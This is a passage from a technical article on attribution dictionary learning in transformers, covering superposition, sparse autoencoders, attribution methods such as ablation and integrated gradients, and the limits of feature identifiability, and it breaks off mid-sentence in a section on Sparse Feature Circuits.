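# Attribution dictionary learning: decomposing transformer computation into sparse features linked by attributions

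## Transformers, features and attributions

Attribution dictionary learning is the problem of describing a transformer's computation as sparse features linked by attributions. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. A feature is a unit that is active on few inputs and ideally represents one concept or one step of the computation. An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to another feature, or to the model's output, on a given input. The term refers to a goal rather than a single algorithm, and no existing method fully achieves it.

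Decomposing a transformer's computation into sparse features linked by attributions is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Training sets billions of numerical weights without revealing what they do. If the decomposition worked, a researcher could trace one of the model's answers back through parts small enough to understand.

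### The transformer as a running sum

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. At each token position the model keeps a vector. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A standard layer has two parts, a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), so after $L$ layers the stream is

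$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the heads and MLPs. A final matrix turns $h_L$ into logits. That step is linear too, so the logit of any particular token is itself a sum with one term per head and one per MLP, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. (The model also rescales the stream before each part reads it. Most analyses treat the scale as a constant for the input at hand.)

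*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Multiplying the weights with which one part of the model writes to the stream by the weights with which a later part reads from it gives a "virtual weight" for the direct connection between the two, however many layers lie in between. There is no reason to expect an individual coordinate of the stream to stand for anything, because one could rotate every vector in the stream and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour.

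Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head adds

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,h_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{h_i^\top W_{QK}\,h_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over the available positions. The matrix $W_{QK}$, the query-key or QK circuit, scores pairs of positions and so determines which positions the head attends to. The matrix $W_{OV}$, the output-value or OV circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form. Elhage and colleagues found errors in small models that follow directly from this split. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK circuit connects "keep" with the current word ("in" or "at"), the OV circuit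 connects "keep" with the next word ("mind" or "bay"), and neither circuit involves all three words.

The same split lets us record the attention weights from one run of the model and then hold them fixed. Every head then performs a linear operation, and in a model made only of attention layers, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. This account no longer explains why each head attended where it did.

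The MLP works on each position separately. It is a sum over neurons,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_u g\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_u\cdot h\right)w^{\text{out}}_u ,$$

where each neuron compares the stream with an input vector, passes the result through an activation function $g$, and adds its output vector in proportion. A common choice of $g$ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With attention weights and scales fixed, $g$ is the only nonlinear step left. It is what lets the model do something when two features occur together that it would do for neither alone, and it is also what stops a researcher from simply multiplying matrices all the way through.

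### Neurons and superposition

Many neurons in an MLP are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them poor units for interpretation, even though they seem like natural ones because $g$ acts on each neuron separately. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that it is active. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point to evidence that attention heads are also polysemantic and that whole layers are too coarse to be useful units.

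The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network uses more features than it has dimensions or neurons, so the features overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is absent four times in five, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout of one feature also picks up some of its neighbours.

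*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example of superposition, storing two features in the single number $h=f_1-f_2$. Each feature is independently equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Reading them back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ gives the right answer unless both are on, in which case they cancel and both look absent. This happens with probability $p^2$, so if each feature is on for one input in a hundred, the scheme fails on one input in ten thousand. The best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse and a nonlinearity can remove the interference.

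Superposition would be very useful in real transformers. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

Superposition does not account for all polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues note that if two perpendicular feature directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models with activations so sparse that superposition was impossible, and still got polysemantic neurons. To explain this, they consider a single on-off neuron that has to help with four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one of them, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.8$. If it fires for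 two, the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.7$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The case against neurons is still open to dispute, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, mention recent findings that the MLP's wide hidden layer is more interpretable as it stands than researchers had assumed.

### Sparse autoencoders

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list from examples. This is dictionary learning. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that reconstructs a model's activations from a small number of active features. Its encoder and decoder are

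$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d\,z+b_d .$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, $z$ has one non-negative entry per feature, and the columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with the constant $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. Without the second term, the hidden layer could copy $x$ with most of its features active. An autoencoder could also lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the feature directions to compensate, so Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues fix the directions at unit length in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Even then, the penalty makes activations smaller than accurate reconstruction requires.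 Later designs control sparsity more directly, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest activations (TopK) or by learning a threshold for each feature (JumpReLU).

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active at once. As an example of current scale, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses publicly released SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. These SAEs have about 16,000 features after each of the model's 26 layers and an L0 near 100, so under 1% of a layer's features are active on a typical token. In total, there are 425,984 features, compared with 239,616 MLP neurons.

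A far smaller experiment in 2023 did much to establish the method. Bricken and colleagues took a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons and trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron matches this feature; the closest responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. An SAE trained on a second transformer with a different random seed found a very similar feature (the activations had a correlation of 0.91).

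These features were hand-picked because they are easy to test, so they show that such features exist but not that all features are this clean. Cunningham and colleagues ran a broader check on deeper models by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then try to predict its activations from the description. SAE features scored better on average than neurons or the directions from older statistical methods. However, individual scores varied widely, from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five features in one dictionary, and the advantage nearly vanished in the model's final layer.

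### What is represented and how it is computed

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because almost everything after its MLP is linear, which makes a feature's effect on the output easy to calculate. In a deeper model, each feature feeds into further attention heads and MLPs, and a list of features does not describe those later computations.

When Gemma-2-2B is given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas and features that promote the answer "Austin" are both active. The model could be working out Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it could be using a memorised link from Dallas straight to Austin, with the Texas features contributing nothing to the answer. Only the connections between features can show which routes the model uses. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations,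 traced those connections and found that it uses both.

The gap comes from the training objective. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) observes that the SAE loss considers only one layer's activations, without the operations that produce or use them. Sharkey and colleagues similarly object that dictionary learning in general decomposes the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms "but not the mechanisms themselves", which lie in the weights and nonlinearities.

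Some of the missing connections are easy to add afterwards. A feature with activation $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, and a later unit that reads the stream with the vector $u$ receives $z_i\,(d_i\cdot u)$ from it. The factor $d_i\cdot u$ is a virtual weight between two features and is the same on every input. An MLP in the path spoils this. The effect of one feature now depends on which neurons are above threshold, and that depends on all the other active features. (Transcoders, sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input, are one response to this difficulty.)

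### Attributions, Jacobians and circuits

A small example shows what an attribution measures and where the choices lie. Suppose two features with activations $a$ and $b$ feed two later ones,

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b),\qquad y_2=ab,$$

and that on some input $a=3$ and $b=1$, so $y_1=5$ and $y_2=3$. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at that point:

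$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\ b&a\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\ 1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its entries are sensitivities. A slight increase in $a$ raises $y_1$ by twice as much. A common way to turn sensitivities into contributions is to multiply each derivative by the activation it is taken with respect to ("gradient × input"). For $y_1$ this gives 6 from $a$ and −1 from $b$, which add up to the true value, 5. For $y_2$ it gives 3 from each, which add up to 6, twice the true value. Each factor gets credit for the whole product, which is reasonable because the product would be zero without either one. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline (here zero) to the actual input. It gives 1.5 to each factor, which restores the correct total. Products like this occur throughout a transformer, because a head multiplies attention weights by the content it copies.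 Holding the attention weights fixed removes the problem, because one factor is then treated as a constant.

Now let $a=1$ and $b=3$. The quantity inside the ReLU is −1, so $y_1=0$ and the first row of the Jacobian is zero. Both gradient methods therefore assign $b$ no influence on $y_1$, even though $b$ is the reason $y_1$ is zero. If $b$ were zero, $y_1$ would be 2. Ablation, which means removing a feature and rerunning the model, detects this effect but requires a separate run for each feature removed.

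In a real model, the variables are features, and sparsity keeps the matrix manageable. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) places one SAE at the input of an MLP and another at its output, then computes the Jacobian between the two sets of features. With $k$ features active on each side, at most $k^2$ entries can be nonzero. For $k=100$, that is 10,000 entries, compared with about 256 million possible pairs between two dictionaries of 16,000 features.

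Together, such connections form a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Some researchers look for a small set of heads and MLPs that reproduces a behaviour across a dataset of prompts. Attribution between features usually works on one prompt at a time, so it gives much more detail but answers a much narrower question. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a graph of how a model computes 57 + 39 covers only that sum. Finding the model's general method of addition requires comparing many related prompts.

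## What the decomposition must achieve and why it is hard

Attribution dictionary learning is not a standard term and has no agreed formal definition, but one can state the goal precisely. For an input $s$, let $x(s)$ be the model's activation vector at a given layer and token position. The task is to find a dictionary of directions $d_i$ for every layer and position, with an activation $z_i(s)\ge 0$ for each feature, and a rule that assigns an attribution $A_{j\to i}(s)$ to each pair of an earlier feature $j$ and a later feature $i$. A full solution would meet seven requirements:

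1. The features reconstruct the activations, $x(s)\approx b+\sum_i z_i(s)\,d_i$, closely enough that the model still works when this sum replaces the original vector.
2. Few features are active on any one input.
3. The activity of each active feature is the sum of its incoming attributions, $z_i(s)=c_i+\sum_j A_{j\to i}(s)$, where $c_i$ is a constant and the sources $j$ include the input tokens.
4. A few of these attributions make up most of the sum.
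5. The attributions predict the effect of interventions. If a researcher removes feature $j$ and reruns the model, $z_i$ falls by about $A_{j\to i}(s)$, and the output changes accordingly.
6. The same connections hold across inputs, so that a graph drawn for one prompt is informative about others.
7. The features also explain attention, meaning where each head looks as well as what it copies.

Existing dictionaries do not reconstruct activations accurately enough. In an experiment cited by Sharkey and colleagues, Gao and colleagues passed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million features, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A common workaround is to treat whatever the dictionary missed as an extra "error" source, so that the attributions still add up, but this leaves that part of the activation unexplained. Engels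 and colleagues could predict much of this error linearly from the original activation, so it is not random noise.

Researchers took up attention late in this work. Anthropic's first attribution graphs, which link the features active on one prompt, used MLP features as nodes. In a later update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, the company described attention as a major missing piece of the method.

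### Sparse activity without sparse connections

One might expect a dictionary with few active features to have few connections as well. A two-bit example shows that it need not. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent bits, each equal to 1 half the time, and let a layer simply copy them to its output. Dictionary P has one feature per bit. Dictionary Q has one feature for each combination other than (0, 0):

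$$q_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad q_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad q_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

These three features write the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the output. Both dictionaries reconstruct the layer exactly.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 | 3 |
| Average number active | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average activity, weighted by decoder length | 1 | 0.85 |
| Edges from the input bits | 2 | 6 |

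Q's activations are sparser because at most one of its features is active at a time. But Q has three times as many edges as P because each of its features depends on both bits. A sparsity penalty on activations therefore selects Q, even though P better describes a layer that copies two bits.

The vector (1, 1) is longer than the other two, so $q_3$ contributes more to the reconstruction per unit of activation. The third row of the table corrects for this by weighting each activation by the length of its decoder vector. Q's penalty becomes $(1+1+\sqrt2)/4\approx 0.85$, which is still below P's penalty of 1. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that this weighted penalty has the same optima, up to rescaling, as the more common practice of fixing every decoder vector at length 1, so Q also has the lower penalty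 under that constraint.

The gap in edges grows quickly with the number of bits. With ten bits, a dictionary with one feature per bit has 10 edges and an average of five active features. A dictionary with one feature per combination has 1,023 features, at most one of which is active at a time, and 10,230 edges.

Attributions computed on single inputs do not reveal the problem. On the input (1, 0), both dictionaries give a graph with one active feature and one nonzero attribution. On (1, 1), both give two attributions. For Q, these are 1 from each bit to $q_3$, along with a constant of −1. If $x_1$ is then removed from the input (1, 1), Q's graph implies that $q_3$ and both output bits should fall to zero. But the second output bit remains, because $q_2$, which was not in the graph, becomes active. With P, only the first bit's feature disappears, as its graph implies. So Q meets the first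 four requirements on every input but fails on interventions. It also does badly on consistency, because $x_1$ acts through $q_1$ on one input and through $q_3$ on another.

This matters less when features are rarer. If each bit is on with probability $p$, the weighted penalty is $2p$ for P and $2p-(2-\sqrt2)\,p^2$ for Q. Q's penalty is always lower, by 15% at $p=1/2$ but only 0.3% at $p=1/100$. Q also needs a third feature, so a dictionary with no spare features would still use P.

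The same thing happens with any data, though, if the dictionary is large enough. Dorrell shows that an unlimited dictionary has an optimum in which every ray of data gets its own feature, where a ray is all the activations that lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias. This is because the penalty measures total distance, and reaching a point by two steps in different directions takes a greater distance than going straight there. With the bias at zero, the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) lie on three rays, and the optimum is Q. If training can also adjust the bias, the optimal bias is the centre of the square. Each of the four combinations then lies on its own ray, and the penalty drops to about 0.71.

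Dorrell also derives a test for whether one more feature would lower the loss. If the penalty has weight $2\lambda$, a new feature lowers the loss whenever some activation has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda$. The penalty makes each active feature of P undershoot by about $\lambda$. On (1, 1), two features undershoot at once, so the error is about $1.4\lambda$ and adding a feature for the pair lowers the loss.

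### No ground truth and no unique answer

In the two-bit example, we can tell which dictionary is right because we know what the layer does. Nobody has that knowledge for a language model, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers have not even settled on a satisfactory definition of a feature. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) offers a partial substitute for specific tasks. Researchers build a dictionary from labelled examples of the attributes that matter to the task, confirm that it describes and controls the model well, and then compare dictionaries learned without labels against it. This works only where they already know which attributes to label.

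Without a known correct dictionary to compare against, one would at least like every training run to produce the same one. Uniqueness can fail even in the easier problem where the dictionary is known and only the activations are missing. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then the vector (1, 1) is both the third direction and the sum of the first two, and more data would not show which decomposition is correct. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) recounts the classical condition for uniqueness, which uses the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, a vector has at most one decomposition into $m$ or fewer features, because subtracting one such decomposition from another would give a dependency among at most $2m$ directions. The spark in this example is 3, so the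 condition guarantees uniqueness only for decompositions into a single feature.

Real SAEs leave some error, so directions that are almost dependent cause trouble too. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has a rival that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on a share of the inputs. Agreement on the dictionary is therefore not enough for agreement on which features are active. They also prove a positive result, which requires low reconstruction error, features that occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and a dictionary $D$ that roughly preserves lengths,

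$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2 ,$$

for every $z$ whose active features come from the combined active sets of two observed inputs. In other words, features that the data bring together must be nearly perpendicular. Two separately trained SAEs that meet these conditions have nearly the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign, and the remaining difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

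Nelson and colleagues then measured how far real SAEs are from this. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 4,096 features, with 40 active at a time. When they paired the most similar features across SAEs, the paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But the overlap between the sets of active features (intersection divided by union) was only 0.40, or about 23 shared features out of 40. Some features recur reliably, like the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found in two transformers. Still, roughly two in five nodes in an attribution graph built on one of these SAEs would have no counterpart in a graph built on another.

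Allowing negative activations raised the overlap to 0.63, about 31 features out of 40, but made reconstruction slightly worse. A more powerful encoder gave the best reconstruction but an overlap of 0.38, so better reconstruction did not bring more agreement. Because the same encoder had made separate runs agree almost perfectly on synthetic data, Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck on real activations.

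The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask what would happen in the most favourable case, where activations really are sums of sparse features. Their analysis covers SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders (dictionaries that describe several layers at once). It assumes features so rare that they can be treated one at a time. Let $u_f$ be the direction of true feature $f$ in the input and $v_f$ its direction in the target. For an SAE the two are the same. The loss is then zero exactly when

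$$v_f=W_D\,\sigma(W_E\,u_f)\quad\text{for every true feature } f,$$

where $W_E$ and $W_D$ are the encoder and decoder matrices and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Recovering the true features satisfies these equations, but when the dictionary has more features than the model, so do many other choices. Tang and colleagues exhibit one in which the encoder's directions are rotated away from the true ones and the decoder's directions compensate. The loss is practically zero, and no learned feature matches a true one.

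Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. Suppose a dictionary has two units to represent two perpendicular features. The first unit responds to both features and outputs the average of their directions, while the second never activates, so it receives no training signal. Neither changing the decoder alone nor making a small change to the encoder alone can reduce the loss. Tang and colleagues prove that such solutions exist for a wide class of ways to merge features. One remedy is to restart inactive units during training, which lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

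To test how often training recovers the true features, Tang and colleagues built synthetic activations from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions and trained dictionaries of 16,000 features on them. They counted a known feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. A TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features, a crosscoder 56% and a transcoder 24%. An SAE with a ReLU and an ordinary sparsity penalty recovered none, and its best matches had an average similarity of 0.21. Since the best matches among 16,000 random directions would average about 0.15, that training run probably failed and is weak evidence about ReLU SAEs in general. The transcoder result is more worrying because its best matches averaged 0.84, which means it learned directions related to the true features without isolating them.

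The benchmark does not test the theory directly. The proofs require each feature to be active on at most one input in $n$, where $n$ is the number of features, which here would be one in 1,000. The synthetic features are active on about one input in 100, so around ten are active on each input. At that density, the theorem's bound on the approximation error is 100 times the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

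### Feature splitting and absorption

A small SAE may have one feature for text in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. A larger SAE trained on the same activations may have separate features for digits in base64, letters in base64 and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues found this pattern in their one-layer model and called it feature splitting. Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, happens within a single dictionary. For example, a feature for "word starting with S" fires on most such words but not on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" fires instead.

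A sparsity penalty produces absorption because absorption can lower total activity without making the reconstruction worse. Suppose a model adds one unit vector for "dog" whenever the text mentions a dog, and a second, perpendicular one for "labrador" when the dog is a labrador. A dictionary with exactly these two features has a total activity of 2 on every labrador. If the diagonal between the two directions replaces the labrador direction, that one feature reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, and the dog feature can stay off, which lowers the penalty. The dictionary still has two features, so limiting its size would not prevent absorption.

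Dorrell turns this into a general condition on optimal dictionaries. If two features in an optimal dictionary have directions at an angle $\theta$, then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range that the second feature's activity covers while the first feature is off. Here the second feature's activity is shifted to have mean zero and rescaled so that its lowest value is −1. Suppose the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador". When "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. This forces $\cos\theta=1$, which would make the two directions identical. A general feature and a special case of it therefore cannot both belong to an optimal dictionary. Splitting avoids this conflict by using one feature per breed, and absorption avoids it by using one feature for labradors and another for all other dogs.

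Real SAEs behave as the condition predicts. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations on text like its training data. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code, and they tended to involve one feature that was active only when another was. Finding no hierarchies in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the model lacks them, because the training objective would have removed them even if the model had them.

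Tang and colleagues also derive absorption from hierarchies of concepts, but they describe it as one of the traps in which training can stop short of the best solution. If that were the whole explanation, better training methods would reduce absorption, whereas on Dorrell's account they would make it more complete. The theories differ because they study different objectives. Tang and colleagues analyse the reconstruction error without a separate penalty on activity, and that penalty is what favours absorption in the labrador example. Dorrell's explanation is therefore more convincing for SAEs trained with such a penalty, but its conditions are necessary rather than sufficient, and they assume an ideal encoder that always finds the best activations.

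Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem. A finer list may help someone browsing features, but splitting is harder to defend when the features are used for attributions. Suppose a later layer uses the fact that an animal is a dog, regardless of breed. After absorption, the attribution comes from the "dog" feature on a prompt about poodles and from the "labrador" feature on a prompt about labradors, so a single connection in the model becomes two in the graph. A researcher who has seen only the poodle prompt would wrongly expect removing "dog" to have the same effect on the labrador prompt.

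The objective can also turn one variable into two nodes. Sun and colleagues found that SAEs for Gemma 2 contain features that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens and come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell solves the case of a single varying quantity exactly. The optimal dictionary represents the quantity with one feature if it is at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise with two opposite features, because feature activations cannot be negative.

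### Features that are rare, spread out or multidimensional

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah listed five hurdles that remained after the early success of SAEs against superposition: missing features, features in superposition across layers, features in superposition across attention heads, interference weights (connections that arise from superposition and serve no purpose), and "zooming out" from individual circuits to the whole model. Olah offered the list as a personal view and was fairly optimistic, since researchers can work on most of these problems in parallel.

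Missing features may be the largest category. An SAE that Anthropic trained on one of its Claude models had 13 million features, including some for individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. The rarest might be impossible to find with any realistic amount of data, and Olah compared them to dark matter. This extrapolation assumes that each place has its own feature, but a model could instead store what it knows about a café by combining features for coffee, a street and a district. If the rare features exist, their contribution ends up in the error term, which an attribution graph cannot break down further.

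Some features are hard to find because they do not belong to any one layer. Once a layer writes a feature to the residual stream, the feature usually stays there, so separate SAEs at the next twenty layers may each learn a copy of it. The graph then contains a chain of twenty nodes that represent no new computation. Several layers can also build up a feature jointly, so a dictionary for any single layer's output captures only a fragment of it. Sharkey and colleagues add that even when a method identifies a representation shared between layers, determining which mechanisms produced it is not straightforward.

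Other features may not be single directions. Olah separates two ideas that the phrase "linear representation" had combined. One is that features add up and grow stronger by scaling, and the other is that each feature is one-dimensional. Olah considers the first much more important, and it can hold without the second. For example, a model might place the days of the week around a circle, with midnight on Tuesday represented between Tuesday and Wednesday. Each of the infinitely many points on the circle then has its own direction.

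An SAE has to cover such a circle with a finite number of features, and that number depends on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty. Each point on the circle lies on its own ray, so by Dorrell's argument the splitting has no natural stopping point. The connections between features are also split. Moving forward by three days is one rotation of the circle, but a dictionary with a feature for each day needs seven edges to represent it, one from each day to the day three later, and the list of edges doesn't show that they are all the same operation.

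The features a model uses may not form a dictionary for its activations at all. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short online posts, lists three assumptions that interpretability researchers often make together: each feature is a single number, this number can be read off the activation by projecting onto a direction, and the activation is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its direction. The third does not follow from the other two. Suppose a model describes 1,000 animals using 50 attributes such as size and furriness, and later layers read both the attributes and the identity of the animal. The vector for "elephant" is then already the sum of the elephant's attributes. A dictionary containing all 1,050 features at the strengths the model reads would count the elephant twice, once as an animal and once as a list of attributes, so its sum would be twice the activation.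 An SAE trained to reconstruct that activation has to drop some of these features or give them the wrong strength.

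## Attributions between sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features but not the connections between them. The most direct way to find those connections is to train SAEs at many points in a model and calculate how much each feature affects later ones through the model's original attention heads and MLPs, without replacing these layers with simpler ones. Because the layers are nonlinear, there are several reasonable ways to define a feature's effect.

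### Ablation, gradients and integrated gradients

Let $m$ be the quantity to explain, such as the difference between the logits of two answers or the activation of a later feature. Ablation changes one feature's activation from $a$ to some other value $a'$, reruns the rest of the model and records the change:

$$\Delta m = m(a')-m(a).$$

Ablation can set a feature to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on a contrasting prompt. It gives the exact effect of that one intervention, but each feature needs its own forward pass. With the Gemma-2-2B SAEs described earlier, a ten-token prompt would need about 26,000 passes.

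Attribution patching replaces the rerun with a first-order estimate:

$$\Delta m\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a'-a).$$

One backward pass gives the derivatives for every feature, so the method requires only two forward passes (one for each prompt) and one backward pass, however many features there are. The reduction in passes is even greater for edges, where *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares one forward pass per edge with a small constant number of passes. When $a'=0$, the estimate is gradient × activation with the sign reversed.

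Integrated gradients averages the derivative at $N$ points on the straight line between the two values:

$$\Delta m\approx(a'-a)\,\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a'+\frac kN(a-a')}.$$

This takes about $N$ times as long. Features in different layers need separate runs if one depends on the other, so the time also grows with depth.

The three methods can give different attributions even for a single ReLU. For example, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The table shows the attribution each method assigns to each input.

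| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating one input at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing either input turns the ReLU off, so each ablation lowers the output by 1. Both derivatives at (1, 1) are also 1. But the ReLU is off for the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and on for the second, so the average derivative is 0.5.

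An attribution method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. Integrated gradients is complete here. The other two methods are not, because each input is necessary and they give each one full credit for the result. However, the 0.5 that integrated gradients assigns to $x_1$ is only half the effect of removing $x_1$. Gradient × activation also adds up if the constant −1 is counted as a third source, since $1+1-1=1$.

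Integrated gradients differs from ablation here because both inputs move together. If only $x_1$ moves while $x_2$ stays at 1, integrated gradients gives 1, the same as ablation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses this one-at-a-time version, which always matches ablation except for the error from using a finite number of steps. That error can be noticeable. For example, when both inputs move together and $N=10$ in the formula above, each input gets 0.4 instead of 0.5 because the ReLU is on at only four of the ten points.

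The main weakness of using a single derivative is saturation, where the function is nearly flat at the current input but not everywhere between there and the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that corresponds to $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the derivative at 1 is only 0.034, so gradient × activation makes $x$ look almost irrelevant.

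The ReLU has a similar flat region. If we start at (0, 0) and patch in values from (1, 1), attribution patching gives both inputs a score of 0 because the derivatives at the starting point are zero. Patching one input at a time also gives 0, because neither input is enough on its own to turn the ReLU on. Integrated gradients still gives 0.5 each. A feature's score can therefore depend on which of two prompts a researcher treats as the original.

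### Sparse Feature Circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a complete method from these estimates. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of Pythia-70M and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of its six layers. They then rewrote each activation vector as

$$x=\sum_i f_i\,v_i+b+\varepsilon ,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. These errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance. Because the sum includes $\varepsilon$, the rewritten model computes exactly what the original did. Each $\varepsilon$ becomes an error node in the graph, alongside the features.

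Marks and colleagues hold $\varepsilon$ constant when they differentiate with respect to a feature. If $\varepsilon$ varied too, raising a feature would lower it by the same amount, since $\varepsilon$ is defined as the activation minus its reconstruction, and every feature would appear to have no effect.

They scored every node at every token position, averaged the scores over a dataset and kept the nodes whose absolute score exceeded a threshold. Attribution patching estimated true ablation effects well in most of the model but underestimated them in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps.

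An edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$ gets the score

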